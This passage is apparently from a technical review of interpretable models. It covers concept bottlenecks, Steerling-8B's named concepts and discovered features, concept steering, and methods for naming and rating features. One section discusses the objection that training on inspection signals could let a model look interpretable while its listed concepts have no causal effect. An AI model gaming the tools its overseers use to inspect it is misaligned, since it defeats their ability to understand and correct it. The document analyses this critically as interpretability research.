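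As in the cardinal example, a small residual can determine the outcome. If the named concepts add 10 to a token's score, the discovered features subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, then concept contribution is 95%, but the final score is 1, the same amount the residual added.

This kind of cancellation is easier when the named and discovered parts encode the same information, and in Steerling-8B they began to do so late in pretraining. The independence penalty stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of the run, then rose to a peak of about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to the model having fewer visible tokens and relying more on its own concept predictions. Both changes happened over the same period, so this one run cannot show how much each mattered. The problem had not appeared in the smaller test models.

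In mid-training, Guide Labs added a second penalty for covariance between the named part and the residual. Overlap between the two heads then fell by 19%, from 1.91 to 1.55. Instruction training increased the overlap again, along with concept contribution. Both had also risen late in pretraining, so a higher concept contribution does not imply a cleaner division between named and discovered information. The penalty would miss nonlinear overlap, such as the disguised copy in the two-bit example.

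In the smaller models, concept contribution, alignment, concept prediction and independence all improved with more computation. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data. Larger models kept named and discovered information further apart and predicted concepts more reliably, while more data brought the named concepts closer to their human meanings. No single split of a computing budget between size and data is therefore best for all four measures.

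Steerling-8B's independence penalty, which rises with overlap, was 1.55. This was lower than the 2.16 predicted by a fit based only on computation, but two and a half times the 0.62 predicted by a fit based on model size and data. The second fit explained the smaller models better.

### Steering the text through a concept

A person can correct a wrong concept value in a bird classifier, but text that a language model is generating often has no right value to restore. Guide Labs therefore tests whether increasing a concept changes what the model writes. To increase a concept, it adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every position still to be filled in, from a chosen layer to the last. It scales each direction so that its largest effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

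Suppressing a concept is harder because subtracting its direction raises the scores of some unrelated tokens. For example, subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" lowers the scores of words like "Publisher" and "Penguin" but raises those of "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore lowers the scores of tokens that the direction promotes and leaves the others unchanged at that step.

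The main test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and, separately, for writing quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either one is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
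| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but it produced worse writing. Even after mid-training, the combined score for steering was no higher than the score for prompting with the earlier model. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength.

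Mid-training included four short phases of steering practice, in which Guide Labs added a concept's direction and penalised the model if the concept's activation stayed low or tokens typical of the concept remained unlikely. In a separate comparison of two 10-billion-token runs, the combined score was 1.09 without this practice and 1.19 with it, while benchmark results were mostly unchanged. The pretrained model scored 1.02, so part of the improvement over it came from the additional training.

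These results show that the named directions can influence the text. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on the same concepts without steering. The three parts of the hidden state add up to h, so adding a direction to h in the last layer changes the token scores even if the concept's activation stays at zero. Any direction that favours suitable words would have a similar effect, whether or not the model normally uses it.

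### What the exact split does and does not guarantee

A post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training concept activations to match labels. It compares this to what it calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The post argues that a model trained this way could appear interpretable even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

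The exact split rules out the simplest version of this problem, in which the model displays concepts that its output layer never uses. If a named concept's activation rises by 0.1 and everything else stays fixed, each token's score changes by exactly 0.1 times the product of the concept's direction and that token's weights. Anyone can calculate this change in advance. The residual must also stay fixed, because recomputing it as h − k̂ − û after the change would cancel the effect completely.

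However, an exact split is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Someone could give an ordinary language model 33,732 random directions with random activations, call everything left over the residual, and get an equally exact split. Steerling-8B differs from that model in ways that have to be measured, including its smaller residual and its ability to recognise concepts in text. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting the named concepts in unseen text.

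A concept's name can also describe only part of what its activation encodes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of an activation called "sports" that also encodes gender. Its calculated contribution to a score would be correct, but a reader would attribute that contribution to sports alone. Pretraining discourages this kind of leakage by substituting true labels for the model's concept predictions, but mid-training phases out the substitution and instruction training does not use it. Without it, the language loss can push extra information into the named activations. Average alignment rose slightly during mid-training, from 3.73 to 3.77, but this rating covers only the words that a concept's direction promotes, so it would not detect extra information in the activation.

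The split also comes late in the computation, after 32 layers. It shows which concepts contributed to a token's score, but not how those layers activated them. Guide Labs does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

The objection would be easier to judge if Guide Labs removed the named part and kept the discovered features, or replaced the named part with one from an unrelated passage, much as Zabounidis and colleagues did with their image classifiers. Guide Labs removed only the residual, which shows that named concepts and discovered features are together enough for several benchmarks, but the discovered features could still account for most of that performance.

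## Attempts to name discovered features after training

A discovered feature has no name, but researchers can look for one after training, usually by comparing the feature with words or by examining the images that activate it most. These methods can produce a name for almost any feature, even if no name fits it well. Researchers usually test a name only on the images that activate the feature most or by checking whether the name suits the class, so the tests don't show what the feature represents when it is weakly active.

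### Matching free vectors to words

Res-CBM, the 2024 method of Shang and colleagues, first fits free vectors that make up for an incomplete concept list, then converts them into words. The words come from a candidate list of nouns and adjectives, which Shang and colleagues collected from descriptions of the objects in images and their properties. The conversion works as follows:

1. Training removes one free vector and adds a new one, which starts at the average of the named concepts' text embeddings plus some noise.
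2. It adjusts the new vector to reduce the task error and, at the same time, a similarity loss: 1 − (average cosine similarity to the M nearest candidate words).
3. It refits the remaining free vectors to whatever error is left.
4. These steps repeat until no free vectors remain.

The new vector does not start from the one it replaces, so its word describes a new feature that serves some of the old one's function and is not strictly a name for the old feature. For example, the word "nectar" helped the model tell honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough" helped it tell hawthorns from peaches. Shang and colleagues explain "nectar" by noting that bees gather it from flowers, although it may not be visible in the photograph.

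The method works best with M = 5 candidate words. With a single candidate, the vector tended to stay fixed on that word, and with many it shifted between words and ended up less similar to any of them. The method assigns every vector a word, even if none on the list fits. The evidence for the names consists of examples, similarity scores and accuracy, with no human evaluation. Adding the new concepts raised average accuracy on six datasets from 58.1% to 70.1%, but the baseline is the incomplete concept list, so this gain doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by replacing free vectors with words.

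Liu and colleagues object that Res-CBM cannot learn a concept outside its candidate list. Their 2025 model learns its vectors without any list. A separate language model, built like GPT-2 and trained to turn CLIP embeddings back into text, then writes a phrase for each vector. This only works if the vectors resemble the embeddings of real phrases, so Liu and colleagues add three training terms:

- a discriminability loss, which pulls each vector towards the images and the name of one class
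- an orthogonality loss, which keeps the vectors different from one another and from the predefined concepts
- an alignment loss, which makes the learned vectors as a group resemble the predefined ones.

They tested the phrases on CUB with two other language models. They used GPT-3.5 to check whether each phrase fitted its class, and GPT-4o to check whether the five most important phrases for an image were at all related to it. The table gives the percentage of phrases that passed each test.

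| Training terms | Fits the class | Relates to the image | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 84.60 |
| + discriminability | 30.0 | 34.8 | 84.36 |
| + orthogonality | 28.9 | 34.1 | 84.29 |
| + alignment | 32.8 | 46.2 | 84.54 |
| Predefined phrases, for comparison | 38.3 | 48.5 | – |

The vectors trained only for accuracy were slightly more useful than the others, but almost none of their phrases passed. A direction can therefore help classify birds without being near anything the translator can turn into a phrase. For vectors trained with all three terms, about two-thirds of the phrases still failed the class test, but so did 62% of the predefined phrases, so comparing the two groups is more informative than either percentage alone.

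Both tests check whether a phrase is true of a bird, not whether it describes the feature it is supposed to name, so a phrase can pass both and still be wrong about the feature. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the learned concepts "yellowish throat", "high-pitched in the trees" and "lays 3-5 eggs". A photograph does not show a bird's song or how many eggs it lays, so the features with the last two names must respond to something else, perhaps the species as a whole.

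### The nearest word to a feature

Other methods discover all their features first and name them afterwards. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, describe the procedure behind DN-CBM, one of the models without named concepts in the earlier accuracy comparison. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, using a large collection of web images and no labels. Each feature c has a learned direction p_c in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so its name can be the closest word:

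name(c) = the word v that maximises cos(p_c, T(v))

T(v) is the text embedding of v, and the vocabulary is the 20,000 most frequent English words. As in Res-CBM, there is always a nearest word, so every feature gets a name.

The name a feature gets depends heavily on the vocabulary. Two features were both named as bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added phrases for these two types to the vocabulary, each feature got the right one. When they instead removed the original word, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after two cities with well-known bridges. A reader who saw only the name "lisbon" could easily think the feature was about the city.

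Rao and colleagues tested the names on a sample of features whose directions were close to their assigned word, moderately close or far from it. People rated whether the images that most activated each feature had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. The images had less in common when the direction was further from its word, so a low cosine similarity is a useful warning that a feature may be inconsistent. The autoencoder's features scored better than CLIP's original units on both questions. Some features were consistent but had inaccurate names, possibly because no single word in the vocabulary described them. Because the study chose features at different distances, its ratings do not show what share of the dictionary's features lack a good name.

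A second test used scene photographs with labelled attributes. Rao and colleagues named the features with those attributes, discarded poor matches and compared the results with the true labels. The Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number found in either, was 18.3%, about the same as for two ten-item lists with three items in common. Searching with CLIP for the attribute names directly gave only 22.0%, so much of the disagreement may come from CLIP or the labels rather than the names.

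The most practical test used Waterbirds-100, in which water birds always appear on water and land birds on land during training, but not at test time. Rao and colleagues trained a model with five concepts per class and then kept only those related to birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered both figures below 29%. The test covers weak activations as well as strong ones, because all of them affect the score. But it only requires the concepts to separate birds from backgrounds, which is much easier than naming each concept precisely.

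### Names from the strongest images

Most image classifiers have no matching text embeddings, so their features have no nearest word. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures instead. The method rewrites a trained classifier's activations as sums of learned directions, which serve as the features, and shows the image crops that best match each one. The model keeps only the most relevant features for each image. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, it keeps about 42 out of 3,000.

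Schrodi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top nine crops for each feature and asked for a description of one to three words. Most labels fitted, but many were poor, especially for abstract features and those not tied to an object. For example, GPT-4o produced "ocean textures" for crops that looked more like a starry sky. They therefore reviewed the labels and corrected or rewrote them where necessary.

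They inspected 100 randomly chosen ImageNet features and found that 12 mixed several meanings among their top nine crops. They did not count the bad labels, but no short name can describe such a mixed feature accurately, so roughly 12% or more of the features lack a good name. The share could be higher because features that look consistent in their top nine crops could still mix meanings in others.

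Schrodi and colleagues also checked some features by editing images. When they removed the blade from a picture of a saw, the corresponding feature's similarity to the image fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. This is stronger evidence than a set of matching crops because it shows the feature responds to the blade and not just to the pictures in which blades appear, but they give only a few such examples.

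In 11 example images, 49 of the new model's 55 most important features were visible, compared with 14 of 55 for a model with concepts written by a language model. Ten people with a machine-learning background found the new model's explanations easier to understand in about two-thirds of 200 comparisons. The participants saw image crops alongside the feature names, some of which people had edited, so the result is weak evidence about automatic naming.

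Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, published in January 2026, automate both the labelling and the review:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and find the 20 images that activate each feature most.
2. A multimodal model, which can read images as well as text, describes each image without naming its class.
3. A language model reads the 20 descriptions and proposes ten phrases that the feature might represent.
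4. The language model scores each phrase from 1 to 10. It favours details that are visible and that separate the classes, and it marks down features of the background. Only phrases scoring above 6 remain.
5. An algorithm selects phrases whose text embeddings together reproduce the image embeddings as closely as possible.
6. The final model rewrites each image embedding as a weighted sum of those text embeddings, discards the remainder and predicts the class from the sum.

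The final model uses the embeddings of the phrases instead of the autoencoder's features, so a wrong phrase does not leave a feature in the model under a false name. But the phrase "yellow beak with colored tip" then describes a direction in CLIP's text space, and nobody has to show that the original feature represented such a beak. The filter also tests phrases rather than features. A feature may lose nine of its ten candidate phrases and keep a good one, so readers could not use the share of rejected phrases to work out how many features lack a name.

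In 39 survey responses, volunteers rated whether the phrases were visible features, whether they described the image faithfully and whether they had a clear causal link to the prediction. The full method scored higher than both a version without the filter and LaBo, which uses phrases written without reference to the images. It did worse than LaBo on food, probably because the multimodal model had difficulty describing a cooked dish without naming it. The survey used only images with correct predictions, and volunteers compared the phrases with the image, not with the features that had produced the phrases.

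### When a name fits only the strongest activations

A feature's name can be too narrow. GPT-4o named one of Schrodi and colleagues' features "motorcycle racing", but one of its nine crops showed a baseball player and another a cyclist. Schrodi and colleagues suspect that the feature represents safety equipment more generally. That mismatch was visible among the crops with the strongest activations, but in the invented example below, it appears only at weaker activations. The feature in the example is active in 200 images, and for simplicity all images in the same row have the same activation.

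| Activation | Images | Images of motorcycle racing | Images with a helmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 8 | 105 |
| **All** | **200** | **30** | **151** |

The name "motorcycle racing" fits all ten of the images that activate the feature most strongly, so anyone who saw those ten would accept it. But it fits only 15% of all the images in which the feature is active. "Helmet" also fits the top ten, and it fits 76% of the full set.

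The weaker activations also affect the predictions. The activations add up to 63 (10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6 + 150 × 0.2), and the racing images account for 17.8 of that, or 28%. If the label predictor is linear, the other 72% of the feature's total contribution to any class comes from images that show no race.

A person who trusts the name could also make a harmful correction. Suppose the feature named "motorcycle racing", which detects helmets, has an activation of 0.6 for a photograph of a cyclist in a helmet. If its weight for the class "cyclist" is 2, it adds 1.2 to that class's score. The person sees no motorcycles and sets the feature to zero, which removes those 1.2 points even though the feature had detected the helmet correctly.

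Testing with images from every row, and some where the feature was inactive, would expose the problem. DN-CBM names each feature using its direction rather than its strongest images, but the people who rated the names saw only the strongest images.

### The cost of keeping only nameable features

In DN-CBM and the selective bottleneck, naming features does not reduce accuracy, because the label predictor uses each feature's value regardless of its name and neither model drops poorly named features. Accuracy can fall when training pushes features towards directions that are easier to name, or when the model replaces the features with text.

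Liu and colleagues' three extra terms do the former, and lowered accuracy on CUB by 0.06 points with carefully selected predefined phrases and 0.33 with random ones. These losses are small, but their model still keeps the learned vectors whose phrases failed the tests. They also tried replacing the learned vectors with captions of sample images, which lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on CIFAR-100. This drop shows that relevant text can still be a poor substitute for the vectors, but it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by naming them, because the captions were not translations of the vectors.

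Gong and colleagues, whose final model contains only phrases that passed the filter, come closest to measuring the loss in accuracy. Across 11 datasets, their model was on average 0.41 points less accurate than a linear predictor on CLIP's image features. The gap reached 1.8 points on skin lesions, which are hard for general-purpose multimodal models to describe in medical terms. The comparison is not exact, because the linear predictor used CLIP's features before CLIP maps them into the space shared by images and text.

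The small gap is also weak evidence that the phrases are right. Gong and colleagues allowed at least 650 phrases per image, and that many independent directions can reproduce most of a 768-number embedding whatever the phrases mean. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced their discovered features with random directions, the model stayed accurate if many directions could be active at once, but its accuracy fell quickly when only a few could. The wording still makes some difference, since Gong and colleagues got higher accuracy with phrases based on the images than with phrases a language model wrote without seeing the images.

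### Discovered features under a common test

While each of these groups tested its names differently, CBM-Bench, the 2026 benchmark from Alshami and colleagues, applies the same measures to DN-CBM and four other models without named concepts. It tests whether each feature has a single recognisable meaning, which an accurate short name requires, but not whether the assigned name is correct.

Two of its measures use the 15 images that activate a feature most. For the Concept Polysemantic Entropy score, a model describes the relevant region of each image in a few words, and the score is high if the descriptions vary. The Visual Polysemanticity Score instead converts the regions into embeddings with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and checks whether they fall into separate clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart, the feature counts as having several meanings.

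The word-based score rates the features of all five models as highly mixed, with CFM and MSAE among the worst, but the visual score rates those two as the best. Both use Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which learn small sets of broad features inside larger sets of more detailed ones. When the visual score counts only widely separated clusters, all five models seem to have mostly single-meaning features, but with a less strict threshold, only CFM and MSAE do.

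Alshami and colleagues prefer their own visual score because it agrees better with example images and with earlier user studies. In their own user study, however, both scores correlated positively with people's judgements to a statistically significant degree, and the visual score's correlation was only numerically stronger. The word-based score may therefore rate features too harshly overall but still be useful for identifying which ones are mixed.

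How much 15 images can show about a feature depends on how often it is active. Excluding features that are never active, the average DN-CBM feature is active in 49% of CUB test images. The average is 9% for MSAE and 1.5% for CFM. Fifteen images are about 0.5% of those that activate an average DN-CBM feature, compared with about 18% for an average CFM feature. Few specific words could describe half of all bird photographs, so a DN-CBM feature's name probably doesn't describe most of the images that activate it, as in the motorcycle example.

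A third measure, semantic coherence, is the average similarity between the regions a feature responds to across all the images in which it is active, again measured with DINOv2. All five models score low, especially on datasets with small object parts, although MSAE does best on average and some of its features are highly coherent. This fits the idea that features look more consistent in the images that activate them most strongly than across all the images that activate them. But named concepts trained on human labels also score only 46–52% on CUB and 34–40% on Pascal-Part, so low coherence is not limited to discovered features. Some of it may come from the method used to locate the regions, which often highlights a whole object when the concept is only one part.

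## Ratings and inspections of discovered features

Named concepts can be unclear too, so the fairest way to judge discovered features is to compare them with named concepts in the same model. In Steerling-8B, discovered features score lower than named concepts on a measure computed from the model, but a language model rates the two about equally. In a vision autoencoder, named units match words better than discovered features do, but they were trained on nearly the same measure used to test them. Researchers who have examined individual unlabelled units have either found mixtures of several things or did not determine what the units meant.

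### Scores for both kinds of concept in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), published in February, compares the model's roughly 33,000 named concepts with its roughly 100,000 discovered features. To interpret a discovered feature, Guide Labs calculates how much its learned direction raises the score of each token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring tokens share a theme, that theme becomes the feature's label. Features found in this way include:

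- British spelling
- the word "you" in six languages
- numbers written as words instead of digits
- typing errors
- broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text's encoding.

The named concepts describe the content of a passage, except for about 130 that cover tone, references to demographic groups and categories relevant to AI alignment. Most of the discovered examples concern the form of a text, often that of a single word, which a label for a whole passage would not capture. They are therefore plausible additions to the named list. But Guide Labs shows only 50 of the discovered features, about one in 2,000.

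It also scored every concept of both kinds in four ways. The table gives the range in which most scores fall.

| Score | Named concepts | Discovered features |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, computed from the model | 0.35–0.45 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Crispness, rated from 0 to 10 | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Usefulness, rated from 0 to 10 | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Controversiality, rated from 0 to 10 | 0–2 | 0–2 |

The coherence score is the harmonic mean of three quantities that Guide Labs calls separation, concentration and coherence. If these were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.15, their ordinary average would be 0.45, but their harmonic mean would be 0.30. The gap between named and discovered concepts could therefore come from a moderate drop in all three quantities or a large drop in one. A language model gave the other three ratings, including crispness, which is its judgement of how sharply defined a concept is.

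Guide Labs concludes that the discovered features are not "filler" and suggests that they may be less coherent because they lack curated labels. Compression is another possible cause, because it limits the discovered features' directions to mixtures of 256 base directions, which leaves them less room to differ from one another. Compression could also explain why named concepts and discovered features occupy separate, neighbouring regions in Guide Labs' two-dimensional map of the directions, regardless of what the features mean.

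### What the language model's ratings leave out

The language model rated each concept from its top tokens and label, not from passages in which the concept was active. A feature's top tokens depend only on its direction, but its contribution to a score also depends on its activation.

Suppose two features have the same direction, which makes "colour", "favour" and "organise" more likely. One is active in text by British writers and the other in any text that mentions London. Their top tokens are identical, so they would receive the same ratings. But the second would also make British spellings more likely in an American's diary of a trip to London, and readers could not tell why from its label.

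The list of a feature's top tokens correctly describes part of the feature's effect. Activations in Steerling-8B are never negative, so an active feature always raises the scores of its top tokens. But the list omits the tokens whose scores the feature lowers. A separate test for named concepts compares their activations with the labels of unseen text, but this test can't be used for discovered features because they have no labels.

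The labels also make the ratings harder to compare. A named concept is named before the model is trained, so its top tokens may not fit the name. A discovered feature's label comes from the same top tokens that the language model then examines, so a good fit is more likely. If the crispness rating depends partly on that fit, it favours discovered features.

The ratings also give every feature equal weight, although some may be active far more often than others. If the most influential features were less clear than average, users would receive worse explanations than the ratings suggest.

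The comparison does not cover the residual, which has no separate units to label. Someone could list the tokens that the residual makes more likely at one position, but the list might be completely different at the next.

Guide Labs also offers readers a game in which they match five labels, such as "SQL Query Keywords" and "Wide-Angle Photography", with five lists of tokens. A reader who guessed would get one pair right on average and all five right once in 120 attempts. But topics this different are easy to tell apart even if the labels are imprecise. A harder game would include labels from closely related concepts, as Guide Labs did when it tested its named concepts with people.

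### The human study of the named concepts

The human study in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* covers only Atlas, the library of named concepts. It tests whether the names describe the text that carries each label, using lists of "lifted words". A word's lift for a concept is

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

For example, if "goalkeeper" appears in 1% of passages labelled as football but in only 0.02% of all passages, its lift is 50. The study had two phases:

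1. Nine people saw lists of lifted words for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They wrote a name for each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept.
2. Eight people saw the lists for 34 concepts with several possible names for each. They rated how well each name fitted, without knowing where it came from or rating any name they had written themselves.

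In the first phase, 55% of the 303 responses gave the list a rating of 4 or 5, and 17% gave it a 1 or 2. Even named concepts can therefore produce lists that people find incoherent. The second phase gave these results:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another participant | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
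| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The scores for the wrong names show that participants did not rate every plausible phrase highly. In direct comparisons, Atlas's name beat a participant's name about 62% of the time. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, so it supports the naming method more than any particular name.

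The lifted words came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B's activations or directions, so the results do not depend on the model. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about the model's named concepts and no evidence about its discovered features.

The labels used to train the named concepts are also imperfect. A language model rated 4.93 million pairs of passages and concepts chosen by the labelling system and gave them an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5. A named concept in Steerling-8B can therefore have a good name but be active in the wrong passages.

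Guide Labs could apply the same method to discovered features by treating the passages where a feature is active as its labelled text. The lifted words would then show when the feature is active, which its top tokens do not. Wrong names from similar features would again provide a baseline.

### Named and discovered units in a vision autoencoder

In December 2025, Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to score the two kinds of unit in their vision autoencoder. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations across a set of images with CLIP's scores for how well each candidate word fits those images. The unit's name is the word whose scores are most similar to its activations, and the degree of similarity is its interpretability score.

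They also measured steerability by holding one unit at a high value while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described a blank white image in one word. The score is the similarity between that word and the unit's name. They set all the other units to zero in one version and left them at their values for the blank image in the other.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability, others at zero | Steerability, others unchanged |
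|---|---|---|---|
| All original discovered features | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Features kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Named units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Features kept and named units together | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The named units match words better than the discovered features do, but they steer LLaVA less reliably than the discovered features that Kulkarni and colleagues kept. Activating the named unit "trees" produced the answer "trees", but activating "canine" produced "computer". One of the discarded features, named "race", produced "truth".

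Both sides of the comparison had an advantage. The named units learned from one CLIP model's scores for how well each concept fitted an image, and the test used a larger CLIP model, so their high interpretability score partly measures how well the training worked. Kulkarni and colleagues had kept only the discovered features that scored high on interpretability and steerability. The named units also had the harder concepts to learn, because they covered only those that the remaining features lacked.

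Replacing low-scoring features with named units raised the average interpretability score from 0.154 to 0.244. Discarding the low-scoring features without adding named units would have raised it to 0.238, so the named units account for very little of the gain. The improvement also appears with six other image-text models as the judge, but that check covers the whole autoencoder without separating named units from discovered ones.

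An average over features can also be misleading. Kulkarni and colleagues divided the original features into four groups, according to whether they scored above or below average on each measure, and switched them off one at a time. Switching off a feature that was low on both measures increased the reconstruction error by about 0.000016 on average, about four times the increase of 0.0000039 for a feature that was high on both. This test suggests that the low-scoring features do more than most to preserve the original activations, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe the group as largely inactive.

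The features that were hardest to name contained useful information, but the named units could supply nearly all of what ImageNet classification needed. Kulkarni and colleagues discarded more than half of the features and trained the named units partly to restore what was lost. With the rebuilt activations, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.1% to 73.8%.

The autoencoder's discovered features also covered some lists of concepts much better than others. They matched 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to ImageNet and 28% of the 20,000 most common English words. The 28% is the least surprising, because many common words do not describe anything visible. The gaps in the two ImageNet lists matter more, because the autoencoder had learned from ImageNet photographs.

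### Whether discovered units match concepts people already use

Yang and colleagues added named slots to an autoencoder for GPT-2 and measured how many units each chosen concept was spread across. If a concept's activation is split equally between four units, its "effective number of features" is four. This number ranged from hundreds to thousands in an ordinary autoencoder, but with named slots it was close to one from the middle layers onwards.

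They also calculated the mutual information gap, which is the difference in information between the two slots that carry the most about a concept, divided by the concept's entropy. The gap averaged 0.173 for six named concepts and 0.000 for the ordinary autoencoder. With 20 named concepts, the figures were 0.035 and 0.004.

Both measures test whether units match concepts chosen in advance. A free feature with an obvious meaning, such as the name of a month, would not count if that meaning was not on the list. Yang and colleagues measured redundancy among the free features by adding up their squared covariances. The total was 4.8 after their usual two-phase training and 157.8 when they skipped the first phase. The lower total means that the features repeat one another less, but it doesn't show whether people would recognise what they represent.

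In a 2022 experiment, Sawada and Nakamura tested more directly whether discovered units learn the concepts that have no named units. They kept the total at 112 units in their bird model while replacing more and more of the named units with discovered ones. For each bird attribute, they found the unit that correlated with it most strongly, then averaged the squared correlations. This average would have stayed about the same if the discovered units had learned the attributes that no longer had named units. It fell roughly as much as in a model with no discovered units, so the discovered units had not individually learned the missing attributes, although they kept the hybrid's task error nearly unchanged.

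The attributes could still have been spread across several units. Sawada and Nakamura also trained a version with 256 discovered units and no named ones, and used a linear classifier to predict the attributes from all the units. The classifier's error was 0.053, compared with 0.028 for the named units in the hybrid. Combinations of discovered units therefore contained a good deal of information about the attributes, even though no single unit corresponded to an attribute.

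*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. In its tests of autoencoder features on a task about words, one feature usually related to several concepts and one concept to several features. Combining features improved the match with a concept but did not give each feature a unique interpretation. A single name per feature, as in Guide Labs' ratings, can therefore be accurate but leave out much of what the feature represents.

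### Saliency maps and covariance patterns

Sawada and Nakamura also inspected individual units in their driving model with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a unit's value. The maps for named concepts such as "Obstacle: car" highlighted reasonable areas. One discovered unit's map highlighted a traffic sign, traffic signals and the cars in front in the same photograph. Sawada and Nakamura describe the unit as an entangled set of concepts that people would understand separately.

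A saliency map shows where a unit responds, but not what it responds to. One of their example photographs shows a green light, yet they also use it to illustrate the named concept "Traffic light is red". A map that highlighted the traffic light would fit "red", "green" or "traffic light" equally well. The same ambiguity affects discovered units, which have no label to suggest the right reading.

The maps also depend on the network beneath the units. The driving model used an object detector that had already learned to find objects such as cars and traffic lights. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced it with an ordinary image classifier, even the maps for named concepts no longer matched those concepts. Some of the apparent meaning in a discovered unit's map may therefore come from the detector. Maps for randomly weighted units on the same detector would help show how much of it does.

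Marcou and colleagues instead plotted the covariance between each of the 20 unlabelled units in their 2026 hybrid and each of the nine named concepts, for two images from the short AwA2 list. The patterns differed between units and between images. Marcou and colleagues suggest that comparing patterns across many images could help people infer what the units encode, but leave this to future work.

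A covariance can show which corrections will affect a unit without showing what the unit means. Suppose a unit rises when a person corrects "flippers" to true and falls when they correct "paws" to true. The unit might represent living in water or having a smooth body, or it might duplicate "flippers". A weak covariance may also partly reflect training, because one of the model's losses discourages direct dependencies between units.

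AwA2 allows a more direct test. The short list omits most of the dataset's attributes, but their labels still exist. Researchers could compare each unlabelled unit with those attributes, alone and in combination, much as Sawada and Nakamura did with birds. But AwA2 assigns attributes to whole species, so a match would not show whether the unit detects the attribute or just recognises the animals that have it.

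### Human raters and random baselines

None of these five groups reports having people rate discovered features alongside named ones from the same model. In the earlier study of features learned from CLIP's embeddings, people rated discovered features, but against CLIP's original units. The language model's ratings of Steerling-8B have not been similarly checked against human ratings of its discovered features.

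Random features would provide another baseline. Guide Labs shows the top tokens for randomly chosen neuron directions from three other language models and says they have no clear pattern. But it does not report crispness ratings for them, so a reader cannot tell how much higher a rating of 7 or 8 out of 10 is than the judge would give to unrelated tokens. A closer comparison would use random mixtures of Steerling-8B's own 256 base directions, labeled the same way as its discovered features.

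Kulkarni and colleagues calculated a baseline for steerability from the original CLIP units that feed into the autoencoder. Those units scored 0.173 on average, compared with 0.232 for the autoencoder's features in the same analysis. When Kulkarni and colleagues counted any feature above 0.173 as steerable, the share of features that were both interpretable and steerable rose from 19% to 29%. But they still defined "interpretable" as above the autoencoder's own average. They gave no baseline for matching features to words, so the discarded features' interpretability score of 0.084 could be close to chance or well above it.
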